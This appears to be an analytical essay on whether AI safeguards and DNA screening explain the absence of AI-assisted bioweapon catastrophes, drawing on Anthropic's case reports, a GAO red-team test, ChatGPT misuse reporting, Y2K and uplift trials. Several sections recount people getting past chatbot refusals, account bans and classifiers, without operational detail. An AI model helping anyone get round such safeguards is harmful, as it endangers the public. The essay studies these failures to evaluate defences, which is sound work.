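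Specialists have welcomed the policy but see limits to it. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal Science, Kevin Esvelt of MIT says that the policy will make DNA harder to misuse but that parts of it are vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that it applies only in the United States and leaves out machines already in use, and that there are other ways to make a dangerous pathogen. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins thinks that US rules could spread screening further because foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

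The new policy can't explain why no catastrophe has happened since 2023, because its main requirements have yet to take effect. Voluntary screening may have stopped or discouraged someone during that time, but its coverage is incomplete. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) write that their biosecurity organisation, Sentinel Bio, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Since these are targets for 2030, the industry probably doesn't meet them yet.

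The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also want the law to go further. In June they signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank. The letter suggests that they don't want to depend on their own safeguards alone. Compulsory screening would also put much of the burden on another industry, DNA manufacturing, although leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed the letter as well.

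### Anthropic's five biological cases

The best public evidence that safeguards work comes from the biological section of Anthropic's September 2026 report. Anthropic believes it is the first company to publish evidence of possible biological weapons work on its own platform. It withheld the names, institutions and countries of the scientists involved.

| Research | What the safeguards did |
| --- | --- |
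| Making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity | The classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application, but Claude later edited some of the research papers |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Classifiers kept the work off stronger models, and the researcher used weaker ones for weeks |
| Studying how relatives of the smallpox virus evade immunity | The classifier let the work through, and Claude drafted a full grant application in about an hour |
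| Building a library of animal venoms and software to optimise them | The work went largely unblocked |
| Redesigning toxins by computer | The work went largely unblocked |

The bird flu case is the strongest evidence that safeguards reduced the help someone got. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. The classifiers did not stop the research, but they limited the researcher to models from Anthropic's weakest class. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited uplift, mostly with data analysis and study design, and much less than its more capable models would have given.

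The mosquito-borne virus case shows that a safeguard can block a request without stopping the person who made it. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. After the classifier blocked the request, Anthropic investigated and found that the work was to take place at a military research institute. In May 2026 it banned the accounts and shared its findings with government authorities and other AI companies. The platform's operator was back within days, the platform began sending biology requests to other companies' more permissive models, and the research continued.

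In the other three cases the classifier worked as designed. It is meant to keep novices away from information about known weapons with catastrophic potential, and this research was outside that scope. The smallpox-related project aimed to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The venom and toxin projects could have produced either medicines or poisons. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot allow all the benefits of such work while preventing all the harm.

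The published facts don't establish that any of the five cases involved a potential attacker. Anthropic writes of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm". Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the report before publication, went further, telling The New York Times that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. The scientists hid who they were, but people in a blocked country have to do that to use Claude for any purpose, including vaccine research. The military institute and the deliberately vague descriptions in one toxin researcher's progress reports are better reasons for suspicion, but neither proves that anyone was building a weapon.

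Anthropic does not think the cases show an imminent threat from biological weapons made with Claude's help, as Bettelheim and Owens (2026) also report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*. The company worries instead that institutions linked to hostile states keep evading its controls to do dual-use research.

None of the five users resembles the unskilled loner of the 2023 warnings, and the report contains no evidence that Anthropic has stopped a novice who was making real progress towards a biological weapon. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so it would have had good reason to include one like that. But the police might have asked it to keep quiet, or the classifiers might have blocked such people too early for anyone to see how serious they were.

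### The ChatGPT queries

On 25 July 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons since the previous summer. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarizes the story in detail. Some users got instructions written at a high school level. Biology and terrorism experts later reviewed the exchanges, and people familiar with the matter said the experts judged some answers "deadly accurate".

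The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that in summer 2025 OpenAI internally rated its new GPT-5 model high-risk, because it could help people with little education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding dangerous answers after the release, but OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals could obstruct health researchers.

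OpenAI banned the users but did not report them to the authorities. It told the Journal that most of the requests concerned poisons, that it trains its models to decline harmful requests, and that it can detect and disrupt attempts to get dangerous biological information. It also said that it refers cases to law enforcement when it judges that there is a credible real-world danger.

That response is partly fair. People usually use poison to kill one person or a few, not thousands, and some of those who asked may have been curious or testing the chatbot. OpenAI did find and ban the users, but only after they had learned from the chatbot's answers.

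Some people got past the refusals and received accurate answers, yet more than a year after the first of these requests, there is no public record of a mass-casualty attack by any of them. This is the most revealing fact for explaining the absence of catastrophes, because refusals can't have stopped these people. Some may have had no wish to attack or lacked the skill, and some could still be working on a plan. Others may have needed more help and lost it when OpenAI closed their accounts, and only in that case would a safeguard deserve credit.

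### The government test

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested safeguards in spring 2026. Its staff posed as ordinary users of the four leading chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in November, two of the chatbots gave useful information for a mass-casualty bombing, and the other two gave useful information for attacks on the electricity grid. This took less than 12 hours in each case. GAO checked the plans with experts and judged them feasible.

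At all four companies, the chatbot refused requests or removed information, or the company suspended an account, but GAO got past the safeguards each time. The information was not new, but the chatbots assembled it into a plan in hours instead of weeks or months. That is a form of uplift even if a patient attacker could have managed without them.

FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that one company counted more than 300 of GAO's prompts. The company classed about a third of the responses as harmless answers, a third as refusals and a third as attempts to steer the user towards something less harmful. By that count, the safeguards performed well, but Kevin Walsh of GAO concluded that they had not, because his team still got what it wanted.

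Walsh is right that an attacker cares about how many answers get through, not the refusal rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each harmful request independently has a 1% chance of succeeding. Someone who makes 300 requests has about a 95% chance of getting at least one answer, but someone the company bans after five requests has about a 5% chance. (One answer is rarely enough for a whole plan, so the real odds would be better for the defenders.) A ban that people can't easily get around may therefore matter more than a small improvement in the refusal rate.

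The test is limited evidence about catastrophes. It did not cover biological weapons, where the companies' safeguards may be much stronger, and GAO's staff were skilled professionals who did not fear arrest. A real attacker would also have to carry out the plan. All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the test. Anthropic objected to how GAO compared the models, and said that it designs its safeguards on the assumption that any single one can fail.

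### From blocked requests to prevented attacks

Companies shouldn't present a count of blocked requests as a count of prevented attacks. The company that reviewed GAO's prompts recorded about 200 refusals and redirections, all in response to government auditors who planned no attack. Students, novelists, journalists and safety researchers trigger safeguards as well. The count shows that safeguards block requests, but not who made them or what those people would have done with an answer.

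To get from blocked people to prevented catastrophes, three more numbers are needed:

*catastrophes prevented = people blocked × share who intend mass harm × share who cannot get equally good help elsewhere × chance that the help would have led to a catastrophe*

The two columns below use invented values for the same 1,000 blocked people.

| Factor | Safeguards matter a lot | Safeguards matter little |
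| --- | --- | --- |
| People blocked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share who intend mass harm | 10% | 0.1% |
| Share who cannot get equally good help elsewhere | 50% | 10% |
| Chance that the help would have led to a catastrophe | 1% | 0.1% |
| Catastrophes prevented | 0.5 | 0.0001 |

The results differ by a factor of 5,000, although a company would report the same number of blocks in both cases. Blocking more people doesn't show that the safeguards worked either, because the extra people may just be curious students.

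There is little public evidence about any of the three missing numbers. Anthropic could not establish what the scientists it investigated intended, and a company that sees only a blocked question knows far less. As for help elsewhere, the platform in the mosquito-borne virus case turned to other companies' models, and some attackers might find open-weight models good enough. The chance that help would have led to a catastrophe depends on the practical barriers, which a company can't observe from its own records.

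Deterrence is even harder to measure, because people who decide not to ask a chatbot for help leave no record. A would-be attacker might reasonably fear that the company running the chatbot would read the conversation and call the police, although OpenAI has made few referrals to the police, so the risk is smaller than he might think. Sentinel Bio wants to use this kind of uncertainty in DNA screening, by keeping would-be attackers from working out which suppliers might let a dangerous order through.

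The evidence that safeguards delay attackers is better, but mixed. Anthropic's bans delayed the operator of the covert platform by only days. A delay of months, however, could stop many would-be attackers. By Righetti's estimates of persistence, if poorer answers turned a one-month project into a three-month one, about two-thirds of the people willing to spend the first month would give up. No company has shown that its safeguards slow anyone down that much.

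Timing also limits how much the safeguards can explain. Anthropic says that its 2025 models, including Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It therefore gave them weaker biological safeguards, aimed mainly at novices, and introduced broader ones with newer models such as Claude Fable 5. If that assessment is right, the 2025 models could have given skilled scientists little dangerous help even without safeguards, though the safeguards may still have mattered for novices.

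Safeguards may have prevented a catastrophe. A single refusal could have discouraged the one person who would otherwise have caused an epidemic, without anyone knowing. Records of blocked requests are weak evidence of whether this happened, because the same records would exist if no such person had ever used a chatbot.

### Who holds the evidence

Most of the evidence belongs to companies with an interest in how people read it. They look responsible when they report many blocked requests, but may invite lawsuits and stricter laws if they report failures. Anthropic withheld identifying details from its biological cases because those details could expose the scientists to harm. This is a good reason, but outsiders can't check what the classifiers blocked or how much help the weaker models gave. According to Bettelheim and Owens, AI companies' consultations with the US government about such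 risks are still voluntary.

Some of Anthropic's findings are more credible because the company had little to gain from admitting them, such as that a banned operator returned within days and that Claude drafted a grant application for a customer who should not have had access. Its claim that the classifiers are robust in the areas they were built for deserves more caution, because it is flattering and rests mainly on two cases. OpenAI's failures became public after current and former employees at AI companies, among others, spoke to The Wall Street Journal. The safeguards did worst in the GAO test, the only one that outsiders designed and ran, though the auditors had set out to defeat them.

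## The prevention paradox: when a warning helps to prevent what it predicts

If safeguards prevented a catastrophe, the people who warned of one may deserve part of the credit, even though its absence makes their warnings look exaggerated. This defence of a failed prediction is sometimes correct, but a forecaster who was simply wrong can use it too.

### Two meanings and a related idea

In 1981 the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described a different prevention paradox, in which a measure that greatly benefits a population "offers little to each participating individual" (quoted in *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine*). Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten million people take a pill that cuts each person's annual risk of death from two in 10,000 to one in 10,000. The pill saves 1,000 lives a year, but 9,999 of every 10,000 people who take it would have had the same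 outcome without it. Public support for such measures may therefore be weak, as *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* explains. DNA screening has this problem, because almost everyone who puts up with the checks is an honest customer.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, people began using "prevention paradox" to mean that successful prevention makes the original warning look mistaken. This is more precisely called the preparedness paradox. The defence of the AI warnings relies on this popular sense rather than Rose's.

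The sociologist Robert Merton described a related mechanism in the 1930s. *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015) lists public predictions among Merton's reasons why events turn out differently from what people expect. If an official forecasts a glut of wheat and farmers respond by planting less, the glut may never come, which would make the forecast a self-defeating prophecy. This mechanism requires the forecast itself to change what people do, whereas the preparedness paradox can occur even if people planned their precautions before anyone gave a warning.

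### The argument applied to AI misuse

To credit the warnings with the absence of an AI misuse catastrophe, someone has to defend four claims:

1. People warned of a catastrophe.
2. The warnings caused companies or governments to act.
3. Those actions were enough to prevent the catastrophe.
4. Without them, the catastrophe would have happened.

There is fairly good evidence that the warnings caused some action. In September 2023, two months after Amodei's Senate testimony, Anthropic published a policy that committed it to stronger protections for models that could substantially help people make weapons of mass destruction. It first applied those protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached that level. A company worried only about its reputation would have little reason to single out these weapons. President Biden's October 2023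 executive order on AI also gave AI's effect on the misuse of synthetic DNA as a reason, and the order led to the DNA screening condition for federal research funding.

Other precautions came too early for the best-known warnings to have caused them. ChatGPT declined many harmful requests from its launch in 2022, and the US government had recommended DNA screening since 2010. Four days before Amodei testified, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models for biological risks. When the same people give the warning and take the precautions, it is also hard to tell whether the warning led to the precautions. Amodei ran the company that adopted the policy, and he would probably have wanted it even if he had never spoken in public.

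The evidence that these actions were enough is much weaker. People got past chatbots' safeguards, the new federal DNA screening policy has not fully taken effect, and no public case shows safeguards preventing a catastrophe.

The claim that a catastrophe would otherwise have happened is the hardest to defend. In the Forecasting Research Institute's scenario, the annual risk of an epidemic was 1.25% without strong safeguards and 0.4% with them. That implies only about one chance in 40 that safeguards prevented an epidemic over three years, assuming they never cause one. Even this overstates the chance, because the scenario assumed more capable AI and stricter safeguards than the world had for most of that time.

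A more modest claim is that the warnings lowered the risk. That could be true even if no catastrophe was coming, just as a seat belt lowers the risk of injury on a journey without a crash. But someone who put the annual risk at 1.25% should have expected three quiet years and doesn't need the prevention paradox to explain them. Someone who put it at 30% does need an explanation, but also has to show that 30% was a reasonable figure, using evidence other than the success of prevention.

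### The year 2000 problem

Both sides of this argument often cite the year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Engineers feared that power, banking, transport and other systems would fail at the same time. *Y2K Aftermath* (Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, 2000) puts American spending on the problem at about $100 billion. Global estimates run from $300 billion to $500 billion, though Thomas warns in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) that the evidence for them is poor.

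Hundreds of things went wrong, but few mattered much. About 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down, and $50 million in American Medicare payments arrived a day late. A faulty Y2K repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. In one of the most serious failures, a British laboratory system used by nine hospitals miscalculated women's ages. More than 150 pregnant women got wrong test results, and women at high risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome were told they needed no further tests.

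Engineers had direct evidence that the Y2K bug would have made some systems fail without repairs, because they could set a computer's clock forward and watch what happened. When a Swedish nuclear plant tried this in 1998, the reactor shut down. At a Chrysler factory, the security system would not let anyone in or out. Thomas also reports that Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. Given this evidence, Gallup's *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate* was too quick to conclude, within days of the uneventful date change, that the doubters had been right.

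These tests show what would have happened to particular machines, but not how badly society would have suffered. In *The Millennium Bug* (1999), finished three weeks before the date, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson looked at what failures would mean in practice. He used the university's survey of more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, which ran everything from kitchens to particle accelerators. None of the faults found would have seriously disrupted the university if staff had ignored them until January. For example, if an electronic door lock failed, someone could fit an ordinary one in half an hour.

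Anderson concluded that the university would not have been much worse off if it had done nothing. But he excluded equipment that manufacturers had already supplied with software fixes, including the expensive scanners. His survey is therefore good evidence that much of the university's own effort was unnecessary, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the manufacturers had also done nothing.

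He had less reason than most to defend a position. In 1996 he had bought a secluded house with a wood-fired stove and a well, partly because he thought the bug might cause civil unrest. By December 1999 the well had broken, and he wasn't sure he could be bothered to fix it.

### Countries and firms that did less

The best way to test whether the Y2K repairs prevented a disaster is to look at places that made fewer of them. Most experts expected trouble there. Quiggin, in *Y2K*, recalls official advice to avoid countries such as Italy and Russia. When a United Nations-sponsored centre forecast only limited disruption, an analyst told Computerworld it was ridiculous to think that Italy and Spain were "suddenly ready". Yet Italy, Spain and Eastern Europe had no serious disruption.

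The economist John Quiggin had doubted the danger since 1998 and regards this as decisive. In *The Y2K scare* (2004), he argues that most of the money was wasted and that organisations should have repaired their most critical systems in advance and the rest only when they failed. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, yet the country escaped, and it had far too many computers for a lack of technology to explain why.

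John Koskinen, who coordinated the White House's response, gave two explanations in an interview with the Office of International Information Programs. Developing countries relied less on digital technology, and they could learn from countries that had started earlier. The Senate Special Committee added that multinational companies had repaired their foreign operations, that latecomers did more work in the last two months than outsiders realised, and that some simply set their computers' clocks back. According to Thomas, the cost of repairs also fell from one or two dollars per line of code in 1996 to a few cents as automated tools improved.

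Quiggin replies that if latecomers could benefit from other countries' work, Australia should have waited too. That is a fair criticism of Australia, but not every country could have waited, because someone had to write the tools and persuade suppliers to fix their products.

Italy also did more than its reputation suggests. Thomas quotes estimates that it spent $2.5 billion in 1999, or about $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States and $38 in Venezuela. (Telephone lines are a crude substitute for the number of computer systems, which nobody had counted.) By this measure, Italy spent about half as much as the United States, so its experience is better evidence of whether the extra American spending was worthwhile than of what would have happened with no prevention.

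Small firms are an equally awkward comparison. Anderson thought the average British small business owner was doing nothing, and was right to. But CNN Money's *Small biz not bugged by Y2K* (1999) reported an American survey of more than 400 executives at firms with sales of $1 million to $5 million, most of whom said they were ready. Some small firms may have avoided trouble because they had prepared, and others because a failed accounting program was easy to replace.

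Quiggin thinks the outcome was predictable by mid-1999. Gartner, a consultancy, had estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would come during 1999, 10% on 1 January 2000 and 55% during the rest of 2000. Reportedly, no critical system had failed in 1999, even in badly prepared organisations, so he put the best estimate for 2000 at zero. He was a little overconfident, because if the expected number of critical failures in 1999 had been one, there would still have been a 37% chance of seeing none, and the expected number for 2000 would have been nearly two.

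Some of the early alarm was certainly mistaken. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips, the small computers inside machinery, to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests pointed to a failure rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower.

Analysts still disagree partly because the record is poor. Companies had no reason to publicise their failures, and the Senate committee found that 32 countries had officially reported no incidents even though reliable news services had reported many in those countries. Quiggin complains that Australia's official report on a programme costing about A$12 billion was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits. Most of the people assessing the work also had a stake in the conclusion. Thomas had led Y2K consulting at Deloitte, Koskinen was assessing his own programme, and Quiggin had publicly predicted that little would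 happen.

The repairs almost certainly prevented many real failures, a few of them dangerous. But the countries that did less had only mild problems, which is strong evidence against the predictions of social collapse. Much of the later spending probably achieved very little.

### Ozone depletion

The warning about the ozone layer is a much clearer example of one that worked. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that later phased out CFCs.

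Scientists can estimate what would have happened without the treaty because they understand the chemistry and can measure the gases. Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated that world in 2009. If production of ozone-destroying chemicals had kept growing by 3% a year, about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. Slower growth would have delayed the damage, so the date is uncertain, but ozone would still have declined.

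Measurements support the simulation. Concentrations of the main CFCs fell after the controls took effect, and the Antarctic ozone layer has begun to recover. Scientists also detected a violation of the controls. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

The AI case has no equivalent of this evidence. Nobody can measure how many people would have attempted an attack, and attackers' plans, unlike the chemistry of chlorine, change in response to safeguards. The ozone hole was also a visible part of the predicted harm, so governments did not have to rely entirely on a forecast.

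### Whether the paradox can excuse any failed forecast

Quiggin's most general objection is that incentives favored repairing everything. An official who advised waiting for systems to fail risked blame and perhaps a lawsuit, while one who advised full repair risked almost nothing. A disaster would show that the danger had been real, and the absence of one "could always be attributed to the success of the remediation program". Someone who warns of AI misuse is similarly protected from blame as long as nobody asks what evidence would count against the warning.

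The defence can be tested wherever some places, firms or models went without the preventive measure. Suppose a forecaster gives each unprepared country a 30% chance of severe disruption, and 20 unprepared countries all escape it. If their chances were independent, the forecast implied only a 0.08% chance of that outcome. The forecaster could say that other countries' repairs protected them too, but this is much more convincing from someone who said so beforehand. Government Executive (1999) reported in December that the International Y2K Cooperation Center expected only a moderate impact worldwide. The analysts who had told travellers to avoid Italy have a weaker claim to the defence.

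For AI, open-weight models can serve as the comparison because they lack most of the companies' safeguards. Catastrophes would probably be too rare to compare even without safeguards, so researchers must also compare more frequent events, such as failed attempts.

### What to say in advance

Anyone who may later want to claim that a warning helped to prevent a catastrophe should say beforehand what event they expect, by what date, and how likely it is with and without a particular measure. They should also say how the measure would work and what they expect to happen where nobody adopts it. For example, they might estimate a 6% chance of an AI-assisted epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths by 2030 without compulsory DNA screening and a 2% chance with it, and predict that attempts to obtain dangerous DNA will shift towards suppliers that don't screen. If screening spreads and no such shift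 appears, that would count against the warning even though no epidemic has occurred.

Anderson did part of this in July 1998. He told colleagues that there was a 5% chance of serious national disruption, a 15% chance of significant local disruption, a 60% chance of indirect harm from business failures abroad and a 20% chance of no measurable economic damage. The last of these was closest to what happened. He had called it "quite possible but don't bet on it", so he could admit that he had been somewhat too pessimistic without claiming that the repairs had prevented a disaster.

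The Forecasting Research Institute's experts came closer to meeting the full standard, since they gave probabilities with and without named safeguards. In his testimony, Amodei gave a time frame and said the danger depended on a lack of guardrails, so he can fairly point out that companies have since built some. But he did not say how likely an attack was without guardrails, or which ones would be enough, so he can't fairly claim the absence of an attack as a success for his warning.

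## The view that dangerous capabilities had not yet arrived

Safeguards may have had nothing to prevent for much of the time since 2023. If chatbots could give a would-be mass killer little more help than a search engine could, that is enough to explain why no catastrophe occurred in 2023 and 2024, and the warnings of those years were early rather than wrong. This explanation is convincing up to about spring 2025. It is weaker after that because AI companies could no longer rule out that their models would help a novice.

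### GPT-2

Well before ChatGPT appeared, AI developers were warning about models that could not yet do much harm. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write coherent paragraphs, but declined to release the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which lists Amodei among its authors, named the uses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts and spam. OpenAI called withholding the full version an experiment and was not sure the decision was right. It knew other researchers could build a similar model, but hoped to give them more time to discuss the consequences.

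OpenAI then released larger and larger versions of GPT-2 over nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that this staged release left time between versions to study risks and benefits. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. The company acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, and it expected misuse to become more likely as the generated text improved.

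Critics had thought OpenAI's caution excessive from the start. According to VentureBeat, François Chollet, who created a popular programming library for AI, called it fear-mongering and a publicity stunt. EFF, a digital rights group, objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing up its claims. Oren Etzioni, who ran a research institute that had also released a model in stages, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual approach but questioned "all the fanfare".

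As far as anyone can tell, the critics were right about GPT-2 itself. But better models brought the misuse that OpenAI had listed. Some criminals were using AI for spam by January 2025, and in 2026 Anthropic disrupted operations that included a network of fake dating apps built to defraud people. The lack of apparent misuse in 2019 therefore did not show that text generators were harmless. The precedent is weaker for weapons, because a fraudster needs little more than convincing text, whereas someone making a biological weapon also needs a laboratory.

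### The trials published in 2024

The first controlled studies of biological uplift tested models from 2023. Neither of the two main studies found a statistically significant effect, but they differ in how large an effect they can rule out.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND study, compared 12 teams of three people. Each team played a malicious group in one of four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult, and had seven weeks to plan a biological attack, with up to 80 hours of work per person. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a chatbot. Specialists in biology and security scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological and for operational feasibility. Because an attack needs both parts to work, the researchers multiplied the two scores and took the square root, so a plan with scores of 9 and 1 would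 get 3 overall instead of the ordinary average of 5.

Teams with chatbots averaged 3.30 and teams without them averaged 3.52. If chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Even a gain of 0.8 points would have raised the average plan to only about 4.3, on a scale where satisfactory plans start at 7.

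The study could not fully separate the effects of weak models from those of working safeguards. One of its two chatbots refused many detailed questions, and that chatbot's users went back to search engines. RAND therefore added a team with experience of getting past refusals, and that team wrote the highest-scoring plan, at 5.24. Mouton and colleagues attributed the score to the team's careful reading of scientific papers, not to the chatbot. Fewer specialists scored this plan, and they did so without the formal discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores. Two further teams, which knew little about biology or chatbots, came last and third from last despite having a chatbot. The researchers concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models of summer 2023, but they did not measure how far beyond.

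OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, with 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and OpenAI randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 as well. Participants had up to five hours to answer five questions, one for each stage from choosing an agent to releasing it. The experts who got GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse, so their results mostly measured what the model could do. The students who got it used the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals.

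With GPT-4, the experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. Researchers make this correction because testing many outcomes will probably produce an apparent effect in one of them by luck. But OpenAI noted that the gain in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

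Matthew Walsh (2024) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that both RAND and OpenAI may have overstated their conclusions. RAND had announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group, although its study covered only planning. OpenAI's result is better read as weak evidence of uplift than as proof that there was none. The company had designed the trial as a "tripwire" to warn when a model became dangerous, and noted that for this purpose, missing a real effect could do far more harm than a false alarm.

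Another of OpenAI's findings supports the sceptics' view. Dangerous biological information was easier to find online than the company had expected, yet bioterrorism was rare. OpenAI concluded that the main obstacle was more likely to be expertise or access to a laboratory. If so, the models of 2023 would not have made much difference even if they had answered questions better.

### When companies could no longer rule it out

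AI companies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger protections. Anthropic's first threshold for weapons of mass destruction concerns help for people with a basic background in science or engineering. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic also requires the protections when it cannot show that a model is safely below the threshold, so a model can trigger them before anyone has proved it dangerous.

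Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model before Claude Opus 4, did not need the stricter protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing them anyway because it expected its next models to come closer to the threshold. Anthropic released Opus 4 with these protections in May 2025, although it still had not determined whether the model needed them. It wanted to test and improve them before they became necessary, and said it might remove them if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

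Anthropic gave its reasons that September in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Within a year, Claude had gone from doing worse than leading experts on the virology troubleshooting test to doing clearly better. In the company's own planning trials, people who used Claude 4 models without safeguards wrote much better plans than people with only the internet. RAND had looked for this kind of effect two years earlier and had not found it.

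OpenAI took a similar step on 17 July 2025, according to its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). It treated ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can browse websites and carry out tasks, as "High" in biology, even though it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could help a novice in the way its threshold describes. OpenAI soon did the same with the reasoning version of GPT-5, again as a precaution.

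These dates show when the companies lost confidence, which may not be when the models became dangerous. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* points out that ChatGPT agent did about as well on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities as earlier models such as o3. If ChatGPT agent could help a novice, o3 probably could have done so in April, though possibly neither could. AI Lab Watch adds that ChatGPT agent was the first product for which OpenAI's safety case depended on safeguards. Until then, the company could argue that its models were not capable enough to be dangerous.

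An experienced virologist already knows most of what a mediocre assistant could explain, so it takes a better model to help an expert than to help a novice. Anthropic said its 2025 models were well below the level needed to help experts, which is consistent with its caution about novices. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that it could not give the same assurance about its current models, because the evidence was no longer certain, but it did not conclude that they can help experts.

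Companies may have commercial reasons to make their models sound powerful, but the stricter classifiers that accompany these statements need extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate researchers. The statements are fairly good evidence that the companies were worried, and weaker evidence that a novice or an expert could have used the models to build a weapon.

### AI-designed viruses and AI agents

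Some of the most recent concern is about specialised programs that help scientists design proteins and other biological molecules. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026) notes that scientists have already grown AI-designed viruses in the laboratory. Kaelber, who studies how viruses move between species, thinks such tools already let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in dangerous ways. He does not think the tools can invent an entirely new virus, or that anyone could make one without specialised supplies.

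His best evidence of progress comes from the design of proteins that attach to a chosen target. About one design in a thousand worked in 2022, and about half did by 2025. Because far fewer designs need testing, a small group with little money can now carry out some projects. This improvement doesn't necessarily extend to designing a pandemic. A laboratory can quickly check whether a protein sticks to its target, but Montague's objection still applies, since nobody can calculate from a design whether a new organism would spread among people.

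These design tools are hard to use without training, but AI agents could change that. An agent is a language model set up to plan a task and carry it out with other software. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could manage the first steps of working with such tools, which could reduce the expertise a person needs. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, warns in its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that agents could open these tools to non-experts and let experts do more harm. But it expects agents that can coordinate several advanced tools through a whole project only "in the near future".

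In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (September 2026) likewise argued that there was still time to build defences before such capabilities became undeniable. So even people worried about these systems think the worst of the danger has yet to arrive. That view fits the lack of catastrophes so far, but it also resembles the warnings of 2019 and 2023.

### Why people warn early

The best argument for warning early is that protections take years to build. Anthropic took 20 months to go from its first policy on dangerous capabilities to the stricter protections for Opus 4. The new US policy on DNA screening will take full effect 17 years after the government first recommended such checks. If people had waited for proof that AI could help a novice make a weapon, most of this work would have started too late.

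Practice in handling high-stakes research can also be useful, and it is best done with a model that turns out to be fairly harmless. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would need many historical examples of how to handle such research, and that the company was using GPT-2 to create one.

If someone forecasts in 2023 that a dangerous capability is two or three years away, they are also forecasting that an AI-enabled catastrophe is unlikely until then. A catastrophe in that period is about equally unlikely if the capability will never arrive. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to one, and two or three years without a catastrophe should hardly change anyone's mind about the forecast.

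Tests of the models are more informative. If the early warnings were right, tests should have found little uplift in 2023 and more in later models. If chatbots only repeat what people can easily find for themselves, uplift should have stayed near zero as the models improved. Uplift on written planning tasks has grown, which supports the early warnings. The evidence on laboratory work is much less clear, because novices in the Active Site trial got no significant benefit from models available in mid-2025.

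### The deadline that keeps moving

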